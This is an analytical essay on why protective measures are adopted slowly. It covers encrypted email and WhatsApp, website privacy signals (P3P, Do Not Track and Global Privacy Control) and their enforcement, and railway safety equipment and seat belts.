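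*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky et al., 2022) measured how often people encrypt email when nobody has asked them to, which laboratory studies cannot show. It used 27 years of data from a large university, covering 37,089 users and 81.6 million emails. Only 5.46 percent of the users had ever used S/MIME or PGP. Users signed 2.8 percent of the emails and encrypted 0.06 percent, or about one in 1,700. They were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP.

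Signing was probably more common because it needs only the sender's key, and many mail programs can do it automatically. Encryption also requires the recipient to have a key, so it becomes more useful as more people have keys.

But the network effect cannot be the whole explanation. Stransky and colleagues found that even among S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so had done most of the work described above, on average only 3.36 percent of the emails between them were encrypted. The researchers blame continuing trouble with keys, and they found that people who used several mail programs encrypted less. These problems probably explain part of the low rate. Users probably also did not think most of their messages were worth even a small extra effort, since much university email is about room bookings and deadlines.

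### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

People may be right not to make the effort that encrypted email requires. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argues that users who reject security advice are usually making a sensible economic choice. He examined advice about passwords, fraudulent websites and certificate warnings, not encrypted email, but his reasoning applies there too.

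If a share p of users suffers harm H each year, even advice that eliminated the attack would save the average user at most p × H a year, so following it should cost less than that. The first two rows below use Herley's figures, and the third is an invented example of a rare disaster.

| Attack | Share of users harmed each year | Time lost per victim | Most time worth spending per user |
|---|---|---|---|
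| Herley's general example | 1% | 10 hours | 6 minutes a year, or about 1 second a day |
| Phishing | 0.37% | 10 hours | 2.22 minutes a year |
| Rare disaster | 0.01% | 10,000 hours | 60 minutes a year |

Phishing uses fake websites to steal passwords, and the standard advice was to inspect web addresses carefully. Herley supposes that this takes a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. Users would then spend 164 times as much time checking addresses as they would lose to phishing.

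He also converts the time into money, valuing it at twice the minimum wage. With about 180 million adults online in the United States, an hour of everyone's time was worth $2.6 billion. A minute a day from each of them would cost $15.9 billion a year and save at most $96 million in clean-up time. The money stolen came to about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks reimbursed most of it.

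The same method applies to PGP, here with invented figures. Suppose setup takes 90 minutes and encrypting a message takes an extra ten seconds. Someone who encrypts 20 messages a day would spend about 20 hours a year on it. Someone who encrypts one sensitive message a month would spend two minutes a year after the initial 90, although each correspondent would also have to set it up. For most people, using PGP for everything isn't worth the time, but occasional use could be worthwhile for anyone with a secret that would do them harm if exposed, if they could get it to work.

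One objection to Herley is that a person's own calculation leaves out harm to others. His population-wide totals include every victim's clean-up time, and his phishing estimate counts stolen money no matter who bears the loss. But a stolen email can also expose the people it mentions, such as a doctor's patient or a journalist's source, while the sender loses little. If counting the harm to those people would make encryption worthwhile, the problem is a lack of demand rather than rational refusal.

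Another objection is that rare disasters can dominate the average harm. Herley argues that users care about this average, while security experts dwell on the worst case. In the table's last row, only one user in 10,000 is harmed each year, but each victim loses the equivalent of about five working years, which would justify an hour of effort a year from every user. Herley admits that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed. The data may be worst for stolen email, because people may never find out that a spy has read their mail.

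His argument is therefore strongest for common attacks that cause modest losses, especially if a bank refunds them. It is much weaker for a dissident whose messages could lead to arrest. It also applies outside email to safeguards, such as approval prompts in AI agents, that interrupt many people to catch a rare event.

### WhatsApp makes encryption the default

WhatsApp encrypted messages without asking users for this effort. In April 2016 the company announced that it had finished adding end-to-end encryption to every message, call, photo and file, including those in group chats. More than a billion people used the app. WhatsApp's founders wrote in *end-to-end encryption* (2016) that users with the latest version "don't have to do a thing".

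WhatsApp creates a user's keys when they install the app. Its server passes the public keys to the user's contacts, and each phone encrypts and decrypts messages automatically. Encryption is always on, so users cannot send an unencrypted message by mistake, as three of Whitten and Tygar's participants did.

People had a reason other than security to use encrypted messaging apps. In *Expert and Non-Expert Attitudes towards (Secure) Instant Messaging*, De Luca and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,510 people, interviewed another 31, and found that people chose a messaging app mainly because of their peers, even when the app advertised its security. Meyer (2016), in *Why WhatsApp’s Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event*, writes that few "normal" people wanted heavy protection for their messages before Edward Snowden revealed the extent of state surveillance in 2013. According to the Electronic Frontier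 Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the vast majority of WhatsApp users in early 2017 did not know the encryption was there.

Those users still helped people with more to hide. EFF pointed out that because so many people used WhatsApp, using it was not in itself evidence of secretive activity. PGP users stood out more, and earlier research had found that people associated encryption with paranoia. *Secrecy, Flagging, and Paranoia Revisited* reports that this association has since weakened but not disappeared.

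WhatsApp and PGP differed in control as well as effort. WhatsApp ran the servers and wrote the app at both ends of every conversation, so it could switch encryption on for everyone. No company has that power over email, which passes between many providers and programs. According to *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt* (bfswa, 2025), most webmail services still have no built-in support for PGP, with Proton a notable exception.

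Instagram is a closer comparison to WhatsApp because Meta owns both. It offered end-to-end encryption only in some regions, and users had to turn it on separately for each chat. EFF describes this as a four-step process that few people knew about. Meta removed the feature in May 2026. Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* quotes the company's explanation that "very few people were opting in".

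Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that Meta's design made low use predictable, so the numbers do not independently measure what users wanted. This is a good objection, but it also applies to WhatsApp's success, because people who keep a free default have not shown that they would give up anything for it.

Meta may also have had other reasons for removing the feature. Sifaoui mentions advertising and a new American law on removing intimate images, but gives no evidence that either was decisive. Encryption can also harm people outside the conversation. In an analysis made public through a lawsuit, Meta projected that encrypting messages by default could cut its reports of child abuse by around 65 percent. A full assessment of encryption would have to include both this harm and the harm from exposed messages.

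### What WhatsApp gave up

WhatsApp users still need to check keys, but most skip this step. If the server gave Alice a false key for Bob, whoever held the matching private key could read her messages and pass them on to him. Alice and Bob can rule this out by scanning a code on each other's phones or comparing a 60-digit number, as Quartz's *WhatsApp, the world’s most popular messaging service, just turned on encryption* explains. Users who do neither are trusting WhatsApp's server to hand out the right keys.

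Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, tested whether people could verify each other's encryption keys in WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. They asked 12 pairs of participants to send a credit card number, make sure they were talking to the right person and keep anyone else from reading the messages. The success rate across the three apps was 14 percent. Most pairs tried to recognise each other on video calls or asked questions only a friend could answer, and neither method checks the key. The researchers told another 24 pairs that they needed to compare keys, but not how to do it. Their success rate was 79 percent, though finding and completing the comparison took about 11 minutes on average.

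WhatsApp also chose convenience when keys change. Suppose Bob loses his phone before receiving Alice's latest message and installs WhatsApp on a new one, which creates a new key. Alice's phone automatically encrypts the waiting message with the new key and resends it. As EFF described the app in January 2017, Alice was warned only after the message had been resent, and only if she had turned warnings on. Someone controlling the server could therefore pretend that Bob had a new phone and obtain the message. Signal, a messaging app designed mainly for security, instead left the message undelivered and let the sender decide whether to resend it.

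*The Guardian* called WhatsApp's behaviour a backdoor. Moxie Marlinspike, who helped create the encryption protocol that both apps use, disagreed in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (2017). He argued that the server cannot detect which users check keys or have turned on warnings, so any interception risks being discovered. WhatsApp also does not resend messages that have already reached the recipient's phone.

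His argument works better against mass surveillance than against an attack on one person. Suppose one user in 1,000 would notice a false key. An attacker who intercepted 5,000 randomly chosen conversations would have less than a 1 percent chance of going unnoticed, but one who intercepted a single conversation would have a 99.9 percent chance. EFF therefore thought WhatsApp's choice was defensible for most people, but suggested that anyone who could be endangered by a single exposed message should consider another app.

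### Wanting privacy and working for it

Most people were unwilling to work for privacy, but they did not object to having it, and a billion of them kept using an app that provided it. Vaziripour and colleagues cite a study by Bai and others in which participants understood that exchanging keys by hand was more secure, but preferred to let a central server do it because that was easier and secure enough.

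PGP was also hard to use, which kept out some people who did want privacy. Most of Whitten and Tygar's participants still failed after trying for 90 minutes. But the university's S/MIME users rarely encrypted even after exchanging certificates, so an easier set-up alone would probably not have made encrypted email common. It would mainly have helped the minority who already had secrets to protect. For everyone else, mail companies would have had to manage the keys and encrypt by default, and users would have had to trust those companies to hand out the right keys.

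## Privacy signals that websites were free to ignore

A browser maker controls only one end of a visit to a website, whereas WhatsApp controlled both ends of every conversation. The browser maker can add a setting that sends sites a request not to track the user, but the sites decide what to do with the information they collect, and many earn money by passing it to advertisers.

### Who bears the harm and who can see it

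Websites decide whether to track visitors, but the visitors bear most of the harm. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) describes externalities like this as a common reason for weak security. In an example borrowed from the economist Hal Varian, people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

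Who has to pay for a harm can affect how well it is prevented. Anderson had earlier studied fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there became careless. American banks spent less on security yet suffered much less fraud, although the countries surely differed in other ways.

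Even buyers who care about security may not get it if they cannot judge what they are buying. Anderson explains this with George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (bad cars). Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, but only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, customers who cannot tell strong security from weak will not pay extra for strong security, so a vendor who spends more to provide it loses money.

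Both problems affect privacy on the web. Suppose a news site earns $5 a year by selling data about each reader, and a reader would pay up to $8 a year to prevent this. Both would gain if the reader paid $6 and the site stopped, but the reader cannot see whether it has stopped. If only half the sites that make this promise keep it, the promise is worth $4 to the reader, which is less than the $5 an honest site gives up. Honest sites therefore stop offering the deal, leaving only dishonest sites, whose promises are worth nothing to the reader.

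Independent evaluation can help buyers tell good products from bad, but Anderson warns that it matters who pays the evaluator. The government both ran the Orange Book evaluations and relied on the results. Under the Common Criteria, a later international scheme, vendors paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, so they could shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions.

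### P3P and the cookie rule

The Platform for Privacy Preferences Project (P3P) was designed to show people how websites would treat their data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2002. Website operators wrote their privacy policies in a fixed vocabulary that software could read. A visitor's browser found the policy through a file at a standard location, compared it with the visitor's settings, and warned the visitor or blocked cookies if the two conflicted.

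A cookie is a piece of data that a website stores in a browser and reads again later. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, often an advertiser, which can use it to recognise the same browser on many sites. P3P also had an optional "compact policy", a string of short codes that a site sent with a cookie to help the browser decide quickly how to handle it. For example, TEL meant that the site used the data for telemarketing, and FIN meant that the data included financial information.

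Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to filter cookies in versions 6, 7 and 8. Its default setting treated third-party cookies as follows:

| What came with the cookie | Result |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked |
| A truthful policy admitting that the company identified people and gave them no choice about it | Blocked |
| A truthful policy describing acceptable practices | Accepted |
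| A false policy describing acceptable practices | Accepted |
| A made-up word | Accepted |

The case in the last row was possible because the browser checked only for combinations of codes that it classed as unacceptable. It skipped codes it did not recognise and did not check whether required ones were missing. An advertiser with objectionable practices could therefore get its cookie accepted by sending almost any text that did not disclose them.

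*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) checked compact policies from 33,139 websites for invalid, missing or conflicting codes and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34 percent. About 98 percent of the faulty policies still got past Internet Explorer's default filter. Amazon's entire policy was "AMZN", which is not a P3P code, and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK".

Many sites had copied their policies from the same few sources. Internet Explorer sometimes misclassified a site's own content as a third party's, and Microsoft suggested on its support pages that sites work around this with the codes "CAO PSA OUR". That policy was invalid, and 2,756 sites in the sample used it. Another 4,360 sites used a policy published in a blog post as a way to get cookies past any privacy setting. It was correctly formed, so it does not count towards the 34 percent. Leon and colleagues checked 30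 of the sites that used it. They could find no ordinary written privacy policy at 15 of them, and the written policies at the other 15 did not match the codes. If the rest were equally inaccurate, almost half of the compact policies in the sample were wrong.

The sample was not random. Most of the sites came from the records of a search engine that looked for P3P policies, and some companies ran hundreds of them. Counting each domain once lowers the error rate from 34 percent to 24 percent. Some errors were honest mistakes, such as swapped letters. But the researchers' software could not detect a false policy written in the correct format, so even 34 percent probably understates how many policies were inaccurate.

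P3P had some legal force. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on, and the US Federal Trade Commission appeared to have the power to punish false ones, but by 2010 it had not done so. Because a false policy was as easy to send as a true one, visitors still couldn't tell good sites from bad. Leon and colleagues thought a stricter browser would have led sites to correct the errors it could detect, but that sites might then have made more errors it couldn't detect.

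P3P was also complicated. In a 2003 test that Leon and colleagues cite, only about 10 percent of 5,739 websites used it, and many of those made technical mistakes. Better enforcement would have made the policies more truthful but no easier to write.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track replaced P3P's vocabulary with a single request not to be tracked. With the setting on, a browser sent "DNT: 1" whenever it fetched a page, image or script, so both the website and any advertisers on the page received it. Researchers proposed the idea in 2009, and every major browser adopted it.

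No law required anyone to obey the signal. California required websites to disclose how they responded to it, but a site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal. Few visitors would read that, and those who did could only stop using the site.

Browser makers could easily add the Do Not Track setting and users could switch it on in seconds, but websites and advertisers bore the cost of obeying it. That cost rose as more people used the signal, which gave websites more reason to ignore it. Suppose a site earns $1 million a year from advertising and loses half its revenue from each visitor it stops tracking. If 5 percent of visitors send the signal, obeying it costs the site $25,000 a year. If half of them do, it costs $250,000.

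In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The draft W3C standard required the signal to reflect a user's choice, and the main American advertising alliance said its members did not have to honour a signal that the browser maker had turned on. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, changed the default settings of the popular Apache web server so that it discarded the signal from Internet Explorer 10, though Apache's developers later withdrew the change. Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in 2015.

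The advertisers were right that a default does not show what users want, but tracking was also a default that most people had not chosen. Turning the privacy signal on by default also put more money at stake, since advertisers could afford to respect a setting that few people found.

The W3C group never settled what a website had to stop doing when it received the signal. It closed in January 2019, citing too little deployment and no sign of planned support. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because trackers could use it to help identify a browser, so turning it on could slightly reduce a user's privacy. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025. Chrome apparently still had it in July 2026, judging by a slide in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026).

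Websites had no reason of their own to want Do Not Track, and ignoring it made financial sense mainly because visitors bore the harm. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the adoption of privacy signals a coordination problem, but this explains little of why websites ignored Do Not Track. A site might have lost less by obeying if its rivals had obeyed too, since advertisers would have had fewer places to take their money. But it could still have earned more than those rivals by continuing to track people, so this was not a stag hunt, in which cooperating is each player's best choice if the others cooperate.

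### The same signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works almost exactly like Do Not Track. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, and scripts on a page can read the same setting. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GPC*, points out that, unlike with Do Not Track, the legal right came before the signal. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 let people tell a business not to sell or share their personal information, but only one business at a time. A group of researchers, browser makers, publishers and advocates proposed GPC in April 2020 to let people tell them all at once, and California's requirement to honour it took effect in January 2021.

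GPC limits websites less than many people wanted Do Not Track to, because a website can still record what visitors do on its own pages. The website isn't allowed to sell that information or share it for advertising based on people's activity across different sites. The law's definition of a sale includes exchanges that don't involve money. The law applies mainly to companies that have high revenue, handle many people's data or depend on selling it for their income.

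California's regulations also address the objections that hurt Do Not Track. The *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, requires a business to treat the signal as a valid opt-out for that browser and any profile linked to it, even a profile without a name. A browser maker can comply by explaining publicly what the signal does, so a website has less room to argue about whether the user meant to opt out. If the signal conflicts with a setting the user chose on that site, the business must follow the signal, though it may point out the conflict.

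In August 2022 California's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which had failed to honour GPC. Penalties have since become more frequent. The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) announced a $2.975 million penalty that November, partly because FedEx had ignored opt-out signals while stating that it did not sell or share personal information. A week later, CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) announced the fine against Hertz, which must also test every three months whether its opt-outs work. The agency ordered Filson, a clothing retailer, to stop passing data from visitors' devices to advertising companies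 until it could certify that it was following the rules.

Fines of this size alone may not deter a large company. If a company earned $2 million a year by ignoring the signal and risked a $3 million fine, it would still profit unless the chance of a fine was more than two in three each year. The $2 million figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out bad publicity and the cost of the testing that regulators order. But it suggests that regulators need to catch offenders often as well as fine them.

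### Measured compliance

Hausladen and colleagues visited 11,708 sites with GPC switched on and looked for the records that sites use to tell advertisers about a visitor's opt-out. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and kept at least one such record, 44 percent opted the visitor out in every record in December 2023, 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent in April. Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data kept any of these records, so the study confirmed an opt-out at roughly 15 percent of such sites. Some of the others may have complied in ways it did not measure.

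An earlier study had found in August 2022 that only 12 percent of sites respected GPC. Hausladen and colleagues describe the rise since then as substantial, but the two studies chose their sites differently. The later one selected sites partly because they already contained code for handling opt-outs, which would tend to raise the percentage it found.

In March 2026 webXray, a company headed by a former Google privacy engineer, visited more than 7,000 popular websites from a Californian internet address. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55 percent of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) gives failure rates of 86 percent for Google, 69 percent for Meta and 50 percent for Microsoft.

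Google replied that webXray had misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. A cookie alone does not prove a violation, because the law restricts selling and sharing data, and a company could set a cookie without doing either. Rijo reports that, according to Google's documentation, the company responds to GPC by showing ads that are not based on the person's interests or past browsing. WebXray also has a commercial interest in finding violations. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that the company sells its tool to lawyers looking for them. The audit is therefore better evidence that tracking cookies remain common than of how many companies break the law. But visitors cannot check what Google does with the cookie it sets, so they have to trust Google.

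Some of the non-compliance is probably accidental. A web page loads hundreds of items in order, and the software that manages opt-outs may load after the first trackers have collected data. The website also has to pass the visitor's choice on to its advertising partners. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites an audit of the advertising industry's own system for doing this, in which 90 percent of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out. GPC makes both problems easier to solve, because the browser sends it with the first request and always in the same form. In the presentation to CalPrivacy, Christo Wilson of Northeastern University counted 223 outside companies whose code reads the signal directly.

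Since January 2026, California has also required websites to confirm that they have processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, finds many of these notices so confusing that he wonders whether the confusion is deliberate. A website can display a false notice as easily as it could once send a false P3P policy, but a regulator can now test the claim and fine the company for it.

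The signal has made much less difference on phones. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2026) found it largely ineffective across 1,811 Android apps. Only 48 of 100 apps checked by hand had an opt-out setting.

### How much the law explains

Do Not Track and GPC are close to a controlled comparison. Both are simple signals that require almost no effort from users and reach a website before its trackers load, so better engineering cannot explain much of the difference in how websites responded. The largest change was that a website could break the law by ignoring GPC.

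Better evidence comes from companies that treat the same signal differently depending on where the user is. Senator Ron Wyden writes in a letter to state attorneys general that some companies honour GPC only for people they believe are in states that require it. Google's documentation likewise describes responding to GPC from users in "applicable states". These companies already have working software that they could apply to everyone, so cost and technical difficulty do not explain why they limit it to certain states. They almost certainly do so because the law requires them to honour the signal only there. Wyden adds that some of the largest American companies honour it everywhere, perhaps because a single rule is simpler to run or because they expect more states to follow.

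The comparison over time is less clear-cut because the two signals differed in other ways. GPC has a narrower purpose and a legal definition, whereas the W3C group never agreed on what Do Not Track required. By the time of GPC, companies had also begun buying software to manage opt-outs for other reasons, including European privacy law. Ashkan Soltani, who helped propose GPC, became the first head of California's privacy agency, which gave the signal unusually close ties to its regulator. Nobody measured compliance with Do Not Track in the same way, so the law's added effect can't be quantified.

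A legal duty without regular enforcement may also achieve little. P3P policies were supposedly binding, but companies lied in them for years. GPC has been backed by a legal duty and some enforcement, yet the best measurements still show widespread failures to honor it years after the Sephora settlement.

Lack of user interest does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports that 94 percent of people in a survey said they would turn GPC on, and 81 percent understood what it did. Survey answers may overstate actual use, but the signal is easy to use once a browser offers it. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox have it built in, while people with other browsers have often had to install an extension.

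California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browser makers to offer such a setting from 1 January 2027. This makes them gatekeepers by law, though users will still decide whether to turn the signal on. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name GPC expressly and require businesses to honour it before they load trackers that sell or share data. Obeying the signal will cost websites more if many more people send it, as it did when Microsoft turned on Do Not Track for everyone. This time websites cannot lawfully ignore it, so compliance rates in 2027 will be a harder test of whether fines are large and frequent enough to make them comply.

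## Train brakes, seat belts and saws: rare harm, liability and mandates

Everett Rogers, the sociologist who wrote the standard textbook on how new ideas spread, used the term "preventive innovation" for anything a person adopts now to make an unwanted event less likely later, such as wearing a seat belt or giving up smoking. Rogers found that such innovations spread slowly because their advantage is hard to see. A farmer who plants a better kind of maize gets a bigger harvest that autumn, but a driver who has worn a seat belt for years without a crash has not yet benefited from it.

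In 1978 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein calculated how small the risk of driving looks on a single trip. About one American car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But people make about 40,000 trips in fifty years of driving, which raises the chance of a fatal accident to about 1 percent and the chance of at least one disabling injury to about a third.

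Herley's way of judging security advice clearly favors wearing seat belts. If buckling up takes five seconds, doing it 40,000 times takes about 56 hours. If a belt prevents 45 percent of deaths and each victim would have lived another 40 years, it saves the average driver roughly 1,600 hours of life. On these numbers, most people who went without belts were making a mistake, whereas Herley thought most people who ignored phishing advice were not.

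Safety devices can go unused even when harm is common. On American railways in the nineteenth century, harm was so common that everyone in the trade expected it.

### Couplers and air brakes

To join two freight cars in the 1870s, a brakeman stood between them as they rolled together. He guided an iron link on one car into a socket on the other and dropped in a pin to hold it. If he mistimed this, the cars could crush his hand or body. To slow the train, brakemen climbed along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a hand brake on each.

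Inventors had already found better ways to couple and brake cars. Eli Janney patented a coupler in 1873 that locked when two cars met and that a worker could release from the side. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869 and soon made an automatic version, in which compressed air holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. By 1880, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, 2,211 American locomotives and 7,224 cars had Westinghouse's brake. The country had several hundred thousand cars.

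Railway workers suffered most of the injuries. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reports that one trainman in nine was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died. Coupling cars accounted for 44 percent of the casualties, and people judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. The railroads paid little for these injuries, because courts generally held that a worker who knew the danger and kept the job had accepted the risk. The railroads would have had to pay for the new equipment, and they generally opposed safety laws as costly and disruptive.

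The same companies put air brakes on passenger trains much sooner, without a law. Passengers could sue, newspapers reported their deaths in lurid detail, and some people refused to travel by train. But passenger cars also mostly stayed together on one company's lines, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from who got hurt.

Freight cars travelled all over the country on other companies' tracks, which created a coordination problem. A worker could stay out of the gap only if both cars had automatic couplers of a compatible type. If cars mix at random, the share of such couplings is the square of the share of cars with the new equipment:

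| Cars with automatic couplers | Both automatic | One of each | Both link and pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 56% | 38% | 6% |

Joining a new coupler to an old one still required a worker to go between the cars, and the parts did not fit each other well. A railroad that converted its cars therefore got little benefit at first and might have made the work more dangerous for a while. Air brakes had a similar problem. The air reached each car through a pipe running back from the locomotive, so one car without a pipe cut off all the cars behind it.

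The industry made some progress by itself. After trials in Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887, the Master Car Builders' Association chose Janney's type of coupler as its standard, and Janney gave up his patent rights to the shape so that other manufacturers could make compatible ones. Meanwhile, several states had passed conflicting safety laws, which led some railroads to favour a single federal rule. In 1889 the Interstate Commerce Commission published its first national statistics, which showed about 300 deaths and 6,800 injuries from coupling in a year. McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done.

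Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893, when about a quarter of railroad equipment had automatic couplers. The law gave railroads until January 1898 to install automatic couplers and enough air brakes for the engineer to control the train. The Interstate Commerce Commission later extended the deadline to August 1900. Each violation carried a $100 fine. The Act also provided that a worker hurt by unlawful equipment had not accepted the risk by staying in the job, which moved some of the cost of injuries to the railroads.

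McDonald gives the number of trainmen and the casualties from coupling and uncoupling for each year. The rates below follow from those figures.

| Year | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
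| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The drop between 1893 and 1894 is too early to credit to the Act. A depression had begun, and railroads were running fewer trains with fewer workers. Even measured from 1894, the injury rate fell by 68 percent by 1908 and the death rate by 38 percent. The *Railway Age Gazette* suspected at the time that better accident reporting was hiding some of the improvement.

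### Positive train control

An air brake works only if somebody applies it. Positive train control (PTC) applies the brakes when the engineer, as Americans call a train driver, fails to:

1. A computer in the locomotive works out where the train is from satellite signals and other sensors, and looks up the speed limits on a stored map.
2. It receives the positions of signals and switches ahead by radio, along with the limits of any work zone.
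3. It keeps calculating how much distance the train needs to stop, based on its speed, its weight and the slope.
4. It warns the engineer shortly before the last point at which the train could stop in time. If the engineer does not respond, it applies the brakes.

The calculation matters because trains stop slowly. A train travelling at 60 miles per hour needs about 1.2 kilometres to stop if it slows by 0.3 metres per second every second.

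The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, first recommended such a system in 1970, after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut. It kept recommending one for almost forty years. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, says it supported the technology for years but repeatedly expressed reservations about requiring it immediately.

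On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran through a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Investigators found that the engineer had been sending text messages. Thirty-four days after the crash, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015. The law covered main lines with regular passenger service and the largest freight railroads' main lines that carried certain poisonous chemicals.

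Most railroads missed the deadline. They had to equip thousands of locomotives and make each one work on other companies' tracks, and some had trouble getting radio frequencies. As the deadline approached, railroads warned that they would stop running passenger trains and carrying the chemicals, so Congress gave them until 2018, with up to two more years for those that had made enough progress. In December 2017 a passenger train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit, and three people died. PTC equipment was already installed on that track but was not yet operating. In December 2020 the regulator announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 miles of route that needed it.

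In 2010 the regulator estimated that over 20 years PTC would cost $13.2 billion and produce $674 million in safety benefits, or about $20 of cost for every $1 of benefit. By the end of the programme, the Safety Board had listed more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. They killed about 300 people, or roughly six a year, which helps explain the low estimate of benefits. Even if PTC prevented a crash like Chatsworth every year, avoiding those 25 deaths a year for 20 years would be worth about $2.2 billion after the same discounting, at the $6 million or so that the government then used as the value of preventing a death. Counting injuries and damage would raise this, but probably not to $13 billion.

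Supporters replied that the estimate left out business gains for the railroads, such as running trains closer together and saving fuel. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the regulator had found the costs greater than the safety benefits, but that there might be business benefits to pursue later. Yet these gains would mostly have gone to the railroads, which had shown little interest in paying for them. Supporters could also point to the chance of a much worse accident. In 2005, a freight train hit a parked one in Graniteville, South Carolina, and released chlorine. Nine people died, most of them from the chlorine, and the same accident in a large city could have killed many more.

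Rational refusal therefore explains the railroads' reluctance better here than it does with couplers. The railroads did not bear all the harm, since federal law capped damages from any one passenger crash at $200 million. The judge who divided that sum among the Chatsworth victims said it was not enough. But even counting everyone's losses, the regulator estimated that the mandate's costs would far exceed its benefits.

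### Seat belts

People in the car industry used to say that "safety doesn't sell", and usually cited Ford's 1956 models as proof. Ford gave these cars stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to impale the driver, and offered padded dashboards and lap belts as extras. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, advertised these features heavily. Chevrolet outsold Ford, and people mocked McNamara for selling safety instead of cars.

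But Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before. Ford's production fell by about 3 percent between the 1955 and 1956 models, from roughly 1.45 million to 1.41 million, while Chevrolet's fell by about 8 percent, from 1.70 million to 1.57 million. These totals aren't evidence that safety attracted buyers, but they aren't evidence that it drove them away either. Orders for the extras are more informative. About 40 percent of buyers reportedly paid for the padding, while accounts of how many ordered belts range from 2 percent to about 14 percent. Padding may have sold better because owners didn't have to think about it once it was installed.

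American manufacturers made front lap belts standard in the mid-1960s, and federal rules required belts in all new cars from 1968. Fifteen years later, observers found only about 14 percent of drivers wearing them.

The government had tried to increase seat belt use by changing the car itself. Most 1974 models had an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. The interlock did increase use. The researcher Leon Robertson observed belts on about 59 percent of drivers in cars with the interlock, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But a faulty sensor, or a dog or bag of groceries on the passenger seat, could also keep the car from starting. Owners had mechanics disconnect the system and complained to Congress. In October 1974 Congress banned the regulator from requiring interlocks or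 any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts lasted. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970. In Britain, front-seat belt use rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent when it became compulsory in 1983. New York passed the first such law in the United States in 1984, and car makers helped pay for the campaign that spread them to other states. Also in 1984, the federal government ordered manufacturers to install air bags or automatic belts, but promised to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed acceptable belt laws by 1989. The states fell short, so Americans got both belt laws and the requirement for air bags or automatic belts.

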